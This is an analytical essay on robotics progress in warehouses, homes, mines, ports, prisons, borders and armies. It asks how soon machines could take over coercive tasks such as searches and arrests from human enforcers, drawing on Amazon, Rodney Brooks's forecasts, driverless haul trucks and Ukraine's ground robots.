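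The causes of the faults resemble the long tail of rare events in driving. A soft toy caught on the edge of a bin, bent and slid to the floor, but it was too soft to trigger the robot's force sensors. The pages of a book folded back against the product next to it. An elastic band shot a product back out. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when it only had to insert or stack a product in free space, but 67% of the time when it had to sweep other products aside first.

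Before the robots receive the products, a person also takes each one out of its delivery crate, checks it for damage and removes unsuitable ones such as liquids. One worker can supply three robots, which together put away about 670 products an hour. Ignoring repairs and cleanup, that is nearly three times what one person can stow by hand. The robots therefore reduce the labor needed per product but do not eliminate it.

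### Amazon's plans for robots and staff

Public claims about newer robots have been less reliable than the engineers' figures. In October 2025 Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a robot with several arms, and said it could already handle about 75% of the types of items at its sites, according to BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation*. Mediafax's *Amazon folosește inteligența artificială pentru a face roboții lucrători mai buni* reports that Amazon's chief robotics technologist told staff the new systems were not experiments.

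Amazon dropped Blue Jay in less than six months and then described it as a prototype. TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* notes that the original announcement had not made this clear. Blue Jay hung from the ceiling and was expensive to build and hard to install. The 75% figure did not measure how often the robot dropped or damaged items. Even if it had handled 75% of items perfectly, people would still have had to handle the other 25%.

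Other projects are continuing. Amazon's Vulcan robots, which sense force as they handle products, work at one site in Washington state and one in Germany, and Infobae reports that Amazon does not plan to use them more widely until 2027. The company also expected to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) reports, based on a week-long warehouse test of about 17,000 picks, that a new method of choosing where to apply suction cups could reduce wrong picks by 38% and drops by 41%.

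In leaked documents, some people at Amazon estimated that automation would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033. JawaPos' *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026) stresses that these were future hires, not planned layoffs. *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*, by Thubron, reports that the robotics team also aimed to automate 75% of operations. Amazon replied that the documents showed only one team's thinking.

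Amazon still had about 1.576 million employees at the end of 2025, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*, so a company can own a million robots and still depend on a large human workforce. The total includes staff who never enter a warehouse, so it can't show how many jobs the robots have replaced.

### Robots in every home

Homes are harder for robots than warehouses because nobody arranges them to suit robots. In January 2007 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, published an article in *Scientific American* called "A Robot in Every Home". He compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s and expected robots to become part of daily life almost everywhere. He gave no date, but personal computers had taken about 30 years to get from that stage to where they were in 2007. At the same pace, robots would be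 common in homes by the late 2030s.

Gates also mentioned that South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013. The country missed this official target, though engineering may not have been the only reason, since the government abolished the ministry in 2008.

A team including the sociologist Ekaterina Hertog published a more careful forecast in 2023. They asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 household tasks could be automated within ten years. The average estimate was 39%, ranging from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping. Shopping can move online without a robot in the house, but tasks like bathing a child require gentle physical contact. The forecast runs until about 2033 and covers only what machines could do, whether or not families buy them.

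Brooks made several household forecasts in 2018, again in the form of "no earlier than" a given year.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006 | South Korean ministry | A robot in every home by 2013 | Missed |
| 2007 | Gates | Robots almost everywhere, with no date | Common only for a few tasks |
| 2018 | Brooks | No laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that can get around almost any US home, and no product before 2030 | Brooks had seen no demonstration by mid-2026 |
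| 2018 | Brooks | No robot before 2028 that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Very likely correct |
| 2018 | Brooks | Dexterous robot hands not generally available before 2030, but available by 2040 | Open |
| 2023 | Hertog and colleagues | 39% of household task time automatable within ten years | Open |

In mid-2026 Brooks worried that he had been too optimistic about robots that can get around a home. The demonstrations he had seen took place on what he called movie sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people. Some company heads expect far more, including one Brooks cites who predicted that humanoid robots would be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots. At least some of the first humanoids on sale still need remote operators for many chores.

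The robot vacuum cleaner is the main exception. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, launched the Roomba in 2002 and has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. The robot works because its task is narrow. It stays on one floor, doesn't have to pick up objects, and does little harm if it bumps into a chair. It can clean up missed dirt the next day, and its owner can pull it out if it gets stuck under a sofa. It could not clear a table. Despite the robot's technical success, iRobot went bankrupt in December 2025.

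### Why hands are so hard to copy

Simple robot grippers work well on simple objects. The most common kind still has two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Suction cups have improved a lot, but they need a surface they can stick to. Brooks notes that companies have changed their packaging to suit suction cups, so part of the progress came from making objects easier to grip.

Human hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They also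 detect stretching and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

Brooks's wider argument is that robots lack training data on touch. Learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language software, but he argues that in all three cases people already had good ways to record and process the right information, such as sound recordings and digital images. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Tesla and Figure, which make humanoid robots, planned to train them largely on video of people doing chores. Brooks thinks this is a mistake because video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press.

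One of Brooks's readers reasonably objected that vision might turn out to be enough for dexterity, since sceptics had been wrong to say that software could never master language without experience of the things words refer to. But the reader also noted that language models had learned from text on the scale of the internet, and that no equivalent collection of skilled hand movements exists. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors in place of human-like touch. Brooks replied that he didn't object to that and was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. His case against dexterous robots is therefore narrower than his essay's title suggests.

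Clutter adds to the problem. A robot in a tidy laboratory can see a cup from every side, but in a kitchen the cup may be behind a kettle and stuck to a plate. The robot has to work out which objects will move when it pulls one. Brooks also points out that people often use their hands without looking, for example to find keys in the inner pocket of a bag. A robot trained only on camera images has no useful information once its hand is inside the bag.

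### Falling

Two-legged robots would be dangerous to stand near even if they had better hands. A humanoid stays upright by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If a correction fails, its stiff metal legs can swing fast enough to injure someone badly. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot that is walking.

Humanoid robots become much more dangerous as they get larger, even if small ones seem safe. Doubling a robot's size in every dimension multiplies its volume and mass by 2³ = 8. Brooks uses this factor to estimate the energy its motors need. The energy of a simple fall equals mass × gravity × height, and the larger robot also falls twice as far, so that energy is 8 × 2 = 16 times as great.

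Manufacturers can make the robots lighter, but a light robot can't carry much or support an adult's weight. The emergency stop normally used on industrial robots doesn't solve the problem either, because it cuts power to the motors, and a two-legged robot without power falls over.

For now, companies can keep humanoids in a separate work area. In a reply to Brooks, someone apparently at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics called 24 months, or September 2027, a "conservative timeline" for a robot that could safely leave that area in an industrial setting. Brooks answered that all timelines seem conservative until they prove too short.

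### Brooks's forecast and the evidence against it

In 2025 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He added that walking humanoids would remain too unsafe to be close to people unless they used new types of mechanical systems. Fortune (2025) reports that he called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

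He knows the field very well, but he sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investors. "Pathetic" is also hard to score, because he allows that dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic. His safety forecast would no longer apply if someone developed a new kind of leg. He makes a more testable claim in his essay, that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

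The strongest evidence against his pessimism comes from learned control models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence published results for a model called π0.5. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in roughly 100 places. The company then tested it in three homes outside that data, where wheeled robots with two arms put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms. The company measured how much of each task the robots completed, so its averages do not show how often they finished a whole task. Three homes are also a small sample, but robots had rarely managed such varied chores in unfamiliar homes.

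A later model, π*0.6, also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence said this training had roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks, and that a robot had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Physical Intelligence then tried a list of everyday tasks by the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks. Brooks had cited the list in September 2025 as examples of what humanoids could not do. By December, robots running the company's software had made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan, among other tasks. They succeeded in roughly half of their attempts, after extra training for each task. That rate is far too low for a product, but robots were completing Brooks's examples sooner than his essay suggested they would. They used simple grippers and had no human-like sense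 of touch, which also weakens his claim that touch is essential.

Companies also use some humanoid robots for paid work. Agility has supplied its two-legged Digit robots to the logistics company GXO since June 2024. By November 2025 they had moved over 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, an average of about 200 a day. Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina, or about 72 an hour. Figure also found that the forearm was the part most likely to fail.

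These jobs show that companies will pay for humanoids, but not that the work is profitable. They also involve repeatedly handling the same few objects, so they are weak evidence of dexterity. The home tests are better evidence, though the robots had wheels and did not have to deal with steps. I think Brooks is probably right about legged robots near people for the next few years, but 2036 is a long way off, and his forecast about hands looks much less secure than his forecasts about taxis did in 2018.

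### Which coercive tasks need hands

Many coercive tasks need no dexterity. A camera can identify people, an armed drone can kill them, and a machine can block a gate, all without handling any objects. Slow progress on robot hands is therefore no reason to expect these tasks to take long to automate.

Other tasks depend on exactly the skills that robots lack:

| Task | What the machine has to do | Closest evidence |
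|---|---|---|
| Searching a person | Feel for hidden objects in pockets and under clothes | People do this by touch, and robots trained only on video have no touch data |
| Searching a home | Climb stairs, open doors and drawers, move things aside | Wheeled robots have tidied rooms in a few unfamiliar homes |
| Restraining someone | Hold a moving body firmly without crushing it | No reliable robot can help even a willing elderly person out of bed |
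| Taking someone away | Lift or drag an adult, often through doors or down stairs | Humanoids carry crates on flat floors |

Elderly care is the closest civilian comparison for an arrest, because both involve controlling the weight of a living person. An arrest is harder because the person fights back. A police robot could be much rougher than a carer, which makes the task easier, but it still has to avoid killing or severely injuring the person if the government wants to question them or put them on trial.

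A machine for arrests would not have to look human, even if companies plan to build humanoid police robots. Amazon got good results by dividing one job among a hook, a plank and a pair of conveyor belts. A government could similarly combine nets, barriers and a vehicle with a locking door. But Amazon's robot relies on a person to prepare each product, and a machine for arrests would also have to handle people who try to escape.

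For some years, it is more likely that machines will find and surround people and fewer officers will search and arrest them. That would still reduce a ruler's dependence on human enforcers. In Seoul, a few dozen loyal officers could have arrested the 14 people on the defence minister's list if machines had done everything else. Clearing 190 lawmakers and their staff out of the Assembly would have required many more officers.

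## Automation in mines, ports and other closed sites

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots spread quickly partly because people stayed out of the area where the robots drove. A warehouse is a closed site, meaning that its owner controls who enters, what moves and how the ground is laid out. Mines and container ports are closed sites too, and driverless vehicles were moving containers in Rotterdam 27 years before Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix. This suggests that if a repressive government can control a street the way an owner controls a mine, it may not have to wait for machines that can cope with ordinary streets.

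### How closing a site makes driving easier

A driverless haul truck, which carries ore and waste rock around a mine, has the same basic job as a robotaxi, but the mine's owner can remove most of the difficulty. Fences and gates keep strangers away. The trucks drive the same few mapped routes all day. Other vehicles report their positions by radio, so a truck doesn't have to recognise a water cart from camera images. A central dispatch system, mostly software, tracks where every truck is going and can keep two of them from reaching a junction together. The trucks stop if a person enters an area where nobody should be.

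The stop rule is the main reason rare situations are manageable. When a haul truck encounters something new, it can stand still until someone drives out to look, and the owner loses a few minutes of production. A car on a freeway may have a second or two to respond correctly.

Australian regulators have put these ideas into guidance. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) recommends separating driverless machines from manned ones where possible, stopping work in bad weather, and using systems that fail to a safe state. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) calls the area where machines may drive themselves the "autonomous operating zone". It advises mines to plan how people enter and leave that zone and how to stop the machines.

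People still enter closed sites to inspect and repair the trucks, maintain the roads, and drive service vehicles. PACE Today describes a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart whose driver suffered minor injuries. The mine had poor procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The cart carried a device that showed the trucks' paths, but its driver did not know what the truck was about to do. Safety on a closed site depends more on having a correct shared plan that everyone follows than on what a machine can recognise.

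### Driverless haul trucks since 2008

Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, in about 2008. The research firm GlobalData counts such trucks worldwide. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Mining Technology, a trade site, and those for 2026 come from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

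| July | China | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 562 | 1,518 | 2,080 |
| 2025 | 2,090 | 1,742 | 3,832 |
| 2026 | 3,843 | 1,841 | 5,684 |

The 2026 total includes trucks that have the equipment but may still have drivers, so the number running without anyone on board is lower.

The number of driverless trucks in the world's mines reached 2,000 about 16 years after the Pilbara trials and passed 5,600 two years later. Chinese mines account for over 90% of the recent increase. Outside China, the fleet grew by 6% in the last year. Even in Australia, where the trials began, Mining Technology put the share of haul trucks that were driverless or ready for driverless operation at "well over 10%", so most still had drivers.

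Preparing the mines probably caused part of the delay, since the work has to be repeated at each one. Under Western Australia's code, a mine that introduces driverless machines should reassess the risks, write new work procedures, and train everyone on site to understand the hazards. The mine also needs a reliable radio network.

When Mining Technology reported the 2025 figures, it expected the total number of these trucks to reach close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the count passed that number by July 2026, more than four years early. A forecaster who extrapolated from the Australian mines would have missed this growth because it came from different manufacturers selling to different customers. Two Chinese companies, Tonly and LGMG, now supply more of these trucks than Komatsu or Caterpillar. Skillings, another trade publication, reports that Tonly has signed an agreement for 800 battery-electric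 ones in Xinjiang, China.

### Container terminals since 1993

The first automated container terminal opened in Rotterdam in 1993. According to *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023), only seven more were running when the 2008–09 financial crisis reached the ports. By the end of 2021 there were 63, including one under construction.

Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 76 automated terminals, or 9% of the world's roughly 850 main container terminals. At 50 of these, machines stack the containers in the yard, but people still drive them there from the ship. Machines do both jobs at the other 26, about 3% of the world total, 32 years after the first automated terminal opened in Rotterdam.

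China started later, with its first automated container terminal in Xiamen in 2016, but moved faster. It had ten by November 2021, according to Xinhua's *China sees largest scale of existing and being-constructed automated container terminals worldwide* (2021), and 18 by January 2024, according to CGTN's *China leads world's automated container terminals amid smart technology boom* (2024). A transport official put the number for 2025 at 30, in Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026). The largest, Yangshan Phase IV in Shanghai, was partly a showcase for the port and a local crane manufacturer. Most of the terminal operators that Knatz and colleagues surveyed said subsidies played no part in their decision to automate, but two in China and two in Japan rated them very important. A government that wants machines for reasons other than profit can evidently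 speed up their adoption.

Automation has not made ports faster in general. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", as Hansa (2021) reports. A port's size, location and organisation mattered more. Knatz and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that a sample of automated ports was 7–15% less productive than conventional ones. In an earlier industry survey, most operators had expected automation to raise productivity by 25–50%. One terminal in Los Angeles planned for its quay cranes to make 27 moves an hour, but they made 20 at first.

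Dockworkers' unions commissioned a study that also found no productivity gain from full automation, according to PortNews' *Automation?*. The unions had an obvious interest in that result, but the forum did not. Two operators also told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that their automated equipment was still slower after several years, contrary to their expectations. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) adds that the investment can take 10 to 20 years or more to pay off, by which time the equipment is wearing out.

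The long tail of unusual cases accounts for some of this, even on fenced sites. Containers with open tops or unusual weights interrupt the automated routine until a person steps in. Rain and fog can obscure the view from a crane's cameras when an operator in the cab could still see. The forum found that automation suits terminals with steady traffic, and that people cope better with peaks and troughs. Rotterdam considered driverless transport between its terminals, which would have taken the machines outside the fence, but rejected it because of the costs and financial risks.

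Automation still made terminals less dependent on workers, which a ruler might want. Knatz and colleagues surveyed senior managers at 32 automated terminals. Five had given the highest importance to removing human disruptions, such as illness and strikes, when they decided to automate, and 11 reported this benefit afterwards. All but one terminal saved on labour. The managers were judging their own companies' projects, so their answers may be too favourable. Still, the survey suggests that an employer will accept slower machines to depend on fewer people.

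Many workers remain, however. Dockworkers still fasten containers on board ships, which is among the most dangerous jobs in a port. Remote operators guide some cranes, clerks check doubtful entries at the gates, and mechanics deal with breakdowns. Global Times (2025) reports that in China a team of about ten can run dozens of machines at once. SupplyChainBrain cites a union-commissioned study of two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, which found that automation had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs.

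Vehicle depots are smaller closed sites that can also be automated. In 2018 Brooks predicted that profitable garages where cars park themselves, with no people inside, would appear no earlier than 2023. Low speeds and familiar vehicles make this much easier than driving in a city, but Waymo's depots still need mechanics and electricians. Brooks also says that his company's warehouse robots work without remote operators, and that anyone nearby can grab one and redirect it. This is useful when the people nearby are cooperative, but prisoners could redirect a guard robot in the same way.

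### What a state could close

Prisons, border strips, checkpoints and districts under curfew all resemble closed sites, but they don't share every feature that makes a mine easy.

| Feature | Mine or port | District under curfew |
|---|---|---|
| No strangers | Staff have permission and training | Residents are still there, a few steps from the street |
| Known routes | The owner builds and clears the roads | The state can map the streets, but residents can block them |
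| Reported positions | Vehicles carry transmitters | Official vehicles do; residents can leave their phones at home |
| Central dispatcher | Directs all the traffic | Directs only the state's machines |
| Stopping for people | The machines wait until the person has gone | The machines are there to deal with people |

A curfew makes watching much easier because a machine can report anyone who is outdoors, whereas on an ordinary afternoon it would have to distinguish protesters from shoppers. It would also report people running from a fire or looking for a doctor, but the government might not care.

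The last row of the table is the biggest problem for the comparison. If the government's machines stop whenever a person comes near, a handful of protesters can halt them all by walking into the street. Without that rule, the machines lack the feature that did most to make mining trucks practical, so the thousands of driverless trucks are no evidence of how the government's machines would perform.

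Port gates are a good civilian comparison for checkpoints. All 20 ports that GAO studied had at least one terminal with automated gates, where cameras and radio tags identify the trucks and containers. Clerks at one terminal dealt with nearly 5,000 trucks a day in person until it automated its gates, and they now work remotely. Most of the people GAO interviewed, including port officials, thought this kind of software improved performance, though they disagreed about automated cranes. A state could identify people at a checkpoint in a similar way. But unlike truck drivers, people with false passes don't want the gate to recognise them, and finding a hidden weapon still takes a search.

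### The prison robots of Pohang

Prisons are among the most closed places where many people live. In 2012 South Korea tested three robot guards in a prison in Pohang. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korean robot prison guards* (2011) puts the project's cost at $864,000 and the planned trial length at one month.

*Robot guards being tested in South Korea* (Yirka, 2012) describes prison robots about five feet tall that rolled along the corridors at night on four wheels. They followed navigation tags on the ceilings, and their software looked for behaviour that might mean trouble. When it detected any, the robot alerted the human guards, who decided what to do. A guard supervised the robots and could steer them with an iPad. Prisoners could use them to call for help.

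The designers automated only surveillance, even though the prison had flat floors, locked cells and tags on the ceiling. "Their job is not cracking down on violent prisoners," one professor on the project told reporters. The designers wanted a later version to carry out body searches but admitted this was some way off, according to Digital Trends' *Meet South Korea's new robotic prison guards*. News coverage at the time describes the plan and the start of the trial but not how well the robots worked.

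A columnist for the Law Gazette recalled an American prison robot from about 20 years earlier. The prison used it in a real incident only once, to film a riot, and it never came back. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a prison can stop being a closed site when its staff most need help.

### Armed sentries on two borders

Border strips are simpler because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to be in them. South Korea had tested automated guards on its border with North Korea by the time of the prison trial, according to The Week's *South Korea's 'humane and friendly' robotic prison guards*. The best known was the SGR-A1, a fixed gun with cameras, made by a company in the Samsung group. It could detect and track a person by itself. The manufacturer said a human operator had to decide whether to fire, although some reports claimed the gun also had an automatic mode.

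Israel installed remotely controlled machine guns along its fence with Gaza from about 2008. Soldiers in control rooms watched the camera images and fired every shot, so the guns were comparable to remotely driven vehicles rather than self-driving ones. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to drop explosives on some of the guns and on communications towers, and its fighters broke through the fence in many places. Hamas had been able to study the fence for years, and it disabled much of the system by hitting a few points at once.

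Both systems needed people to decide whether to shoot, though the machines could probably have aimed and fired on their own. Existing technology is easily good enough to build a gun that shoots at anything warm and upright in an empty strip of land. Closing off an area therefore makes killing easier to automate. It helps much less with automating arrests, because a person is just as hard to hold and carry inside a fence as outside it.

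### Cooperation and the cost of a closed city

Mine workers follow the rules because they want to keep their jobs and avoid being crushed by a truck. They wear the right equipment, stay on the right roads, and report faults. Confined people have the opposite incentive, and plenty of time to learn what confuses a machine. Prisoners could pull down the ceiling tags or block a corridor with a mattress. But most prisoners follow the routine on most days, so machines could take over much of it and leave a small number of human guards for emergencies.

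A ruler cannot keep a whole city closed for long without damaging the economy that pays for the machines. In spring 2022 Shanghai's government confined most of its 25 million people for about two months to contain Covid. The city's economy was nearly 14% smaller that quarter than a year earlier, even though some factories kept running with their workers living on site. The government also needed large numbers of people to guard gates and deliver food. Closing one district at night would cost far less, and might be enough for a ruler who mainly feared a march on the palace.

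Democratic cities have not closed off even small areas for driverless cars. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. Without human drivers, the cars could coordinate with one another or be directed by a central computer, much as trucks are in a mine. In mid-2026 he wrote that no city except perhaps Singapore had considered the idea, and that his prediction was in "grave danger". Robotaxi companies had to make their cars good enough for ordinary streets instead. An autocrat could clear the streets by decree, but the shops and offices along them would still need deliveries, staff and customers.

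## Military ground robots

Section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001, which the US Congress passed in October 2000, set the armed forces a goal that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". The attempts to meet this goal are a better guide to automated coercion than automation at mines and ports, because those are closed sites, while on a battlefield an enemy can plant explosives in the roads, jam the radios and shoot at the machines.

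The goal was meant to spur development rather than to forecast it. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, wanted to push the services towards unmanned warfare by "laying down a marker", and he admitted that they would be starting from scratch (Cole 2000, *Warplanes*). The Army wanted unmanned vehicles as early as 2010, but in 2002 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, was unsure whether the technology could develop fast enough.

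The Army fell far short of the target. Its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army had bought thousands of small robots to deal with roadside bombs but had no unmanned tanks or troop carriers in regular service.

However, the law called only for "remotely controlled technology", which the Soviet army had already used in tanks against Finland in 1939–40. When the deadline arrived, the head of Kairos Autonomi, an unmanned-vehicle company, claimed that the technology already existed (RoboticsTomorrow's *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD* (2015)). He wanted to sell it, but he was probably right that the Army could have fitted remote controls to a third of its vehicles. The Army had little reason to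 do so, because a remotely driven tank still needs a driver and becomes useless when the radio fails.

### The DARPA races

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered prizes to speed up the development of self-driving vehicles. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and none got further than 7.4 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won $2 million with a time of just under seven hours. In 2007 DARPA held a race on a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the 11 finalists completed it.

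Extrapolating from these results to predict driverless army trucks within a few years would have been too optimistic, because the races were easier than driving in a war. DARPA gave the desert teams their route as a list of GPS points and kept the public off the courses, and nobody attacked the vehicles. The races did more for taxis than for the Army, because Google hired several of the leading engineers for the car project that became Waymo.

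### Future Combat Systems

The Army's main hope was Future Combat Systems, which RAND (2012) describes as the largest and most ambitious acquisition programme the Army had ever planned. In 2005 the Army planned to spend $108 billion on 18 kinds of vehicles, aircraft, sensors and munitions, all linked by one information network (GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005)). The programme's ground robots included armed scouts and a carrier called the MULE.

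GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) reports that the Army deferred the heavy armed robot in 2007 and cancelled both versions of the MULE and all nine types of crewed vehicle in 2009. The Army replaced the remaining armed robot with a new design in 2010, then cancelled that design in 2011, along with the navigation system that all these vehicles were supposed to share.

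By then the contractor had finished about 90% of the navigation hardware and 75% of the software. The unfinished software was for the hardest tasks, driving at higher speeds and safely following a soldier on foot. In demonstrations, the system had avoided obstacles and followed another vehicle over varied terrain, but never at the speed the Army required. It had not reached independent testing.

The Army also had other uses for the money, and expected the cancellations to free about $2.5 billion over five years. The Defense Department had never formally approved a requirement for a robot of this kind, despite several attempts. Commanders at war had urgently requested robots to counter roadside bombs, but the department ranked other needs higher, partly because the sensors for detecting bombs weren't mature enough. A team of robotics experts compared the navigation system with six others,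 including Google's car, and found that its basic navigation was not unique. The team noted that the system could drive off road, while the commercial systems had stayed almost entirely on paved roads.

A congressional aide told the reporter Malenic that the Army would have spent over $20 billion on research and development with "very little to show for it". That sum covers the whole programme, including the crewed vehicles and the network, so the Army spent far less than that on robots.

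### SWORDS, LS3 and the Robotic Combat Vehicle

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired remotely. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, but they never fired in combat. In 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge, said that a gun had started moving when nobody meant it to. The Army later clarified that this happened in testing before the robots went to Iraq, and nobody was hurt. Fahey also warned that after one really bad accident, it might be 10 or 20 years before anyone tried again.

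The LS3 was a four-legged carrier that Boston Dynamics built for DARPA and the Marine Corps. It could follow a marine over rough ground with 400 pounds on its back. The Marines shelved it in 2015 because its loud engine would have given away a patrol's position. They also doubted they could repair it in the field.

The US Army began its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), the Army planned light, medium and heavy versions to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, with operators riding in the crewed vehicles. In March 2025 industry sources told Breaking Defense that Textron had won the contract, but the Army cancelled the programme that spring. One Army source objected to paying "almost $3 million per copy". By August the Army had restarted the effort with a commercial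 vehicle and a price limit of $650,000 each, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

None of these American programmes ended because engineers proved the robots could never work. The Army and Marines already had soldiers who could do the job, usually better and for less money. A ruler who doubted his soldiers' obedience would value an obedient robot more, and might have kept funding the work.

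### Russia's Uran-9 in Syria

Russia tried a large armed robot, the Uran-9, in the war in Syria. It is a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, which operators control from a separate truck. Officials praised its performance, but at a conference in June 2018 a researcher from a defence ministry institute described serious faults. Among buildings, the radio link worked at only 300 to 500 metres, although it should have reached several kilometres. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The sensors could find targets only within about two kilometres. The cannon fired late six times and once failed completely, and the robot could not fire accurately while moving.

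The institute concluded that ground robots would not be able to do ordinary combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years, or until 2028 to 2033. Russia still announced in early 2019 that the Uran-9 had entered service. An official announcement that a robot is in service is therefore weak evidence that it works.

### Why ground combat is hard for robots

A ground robot has to cross craters, mud and rubble that an aerial drone can fly over, and its operator often can't see them properly. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, disarmed bombs in Afghanistan in 2013 and once spent nearly 40 minutes driving a robot down a shallow ravine. The robot had four cameras, but none showed what its tracks were about to hit, so he had to stop every few metres and compare the pictures.

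His team's missions failed most often because they lost contact with the robot. A technician then had to approach the bomb in person. In Ukraine, supply routes can run 15 to 20 kilometres through areas under attack, so operators may have to keep a link open for hours while the enemy jams it. A robot that could drive itself would need the link less, but it would have to detect and avoid ground where it could get stuck.

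Telling soldiers from civilians is difficult even with a perfect link. Suppose software classifies 95% of soldiers and 95% of civilians correctly. On a front line with 990 soldiers and ten civilians, it would label about 940 soldiers and, on average, half a civilian as targets. In a town with ten fighters and 990 civilians, the same software would label nine or ten fighters and about 50 civilians as targets, so about five out of six of its targets would be civilians. The software would also have to recognise when a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender.

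Ground robots take a lot of labour to repair because mud, mines and gunfire damage their tracks and motors. American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan used to send broken robots back to factories in Massachusetts. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions, so they can often repair a robot within hours. Units that buy from many manufacturers are less exposed if one factory is bombed, but keeping parts for so many models is "logistical hell", according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*.

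A government using robots in its own cities would benefit from paved streets, nearby workshops and some control over the radio networks, but nearly everyone the robots met would be a civilian.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

The number of ground robots in Ukraine has grown much faster than the American record suggested. Rivero reports that manufacturers delivered 2,000 to the front in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. By July 2026 the defence ministry had contracted for more than 22,000 that year, according to *Defense Forces carried out more than 16,600 missions in one month* (2026). The robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. At that pace, missions double about every four months. Units earn points towards new equipment for each verified mission, which encourages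 them to report every trip but also to make more trips.

Most robots carry supplies or wounded soldiers. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat makes up only 2% of robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of their heaviest users. If that share held across the army, about 500 of August's missions involved combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. The brigade also says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations.

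Ukraine loses many ground robots. One brigade lost two to five a day in late 2025, according to a manufacturer that worked with it. A supply robot costs about $16,000 to $18,000 and makes seven or eight trips before it is hit or breaks down, according to Robot Today's *Future Warfare*. If that number of trips is typical, the 111,377 missions from January to August used up about 15,000 robots, as many as Ukraine received in all of 2025, although workshops could have repaired some of them. One officer said in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five.

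Ukraine accepts these losses, which would force a taxi company to close, because the alternative is to send people. In one case that Bidochko describes, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, but a seventh brought him back alive.

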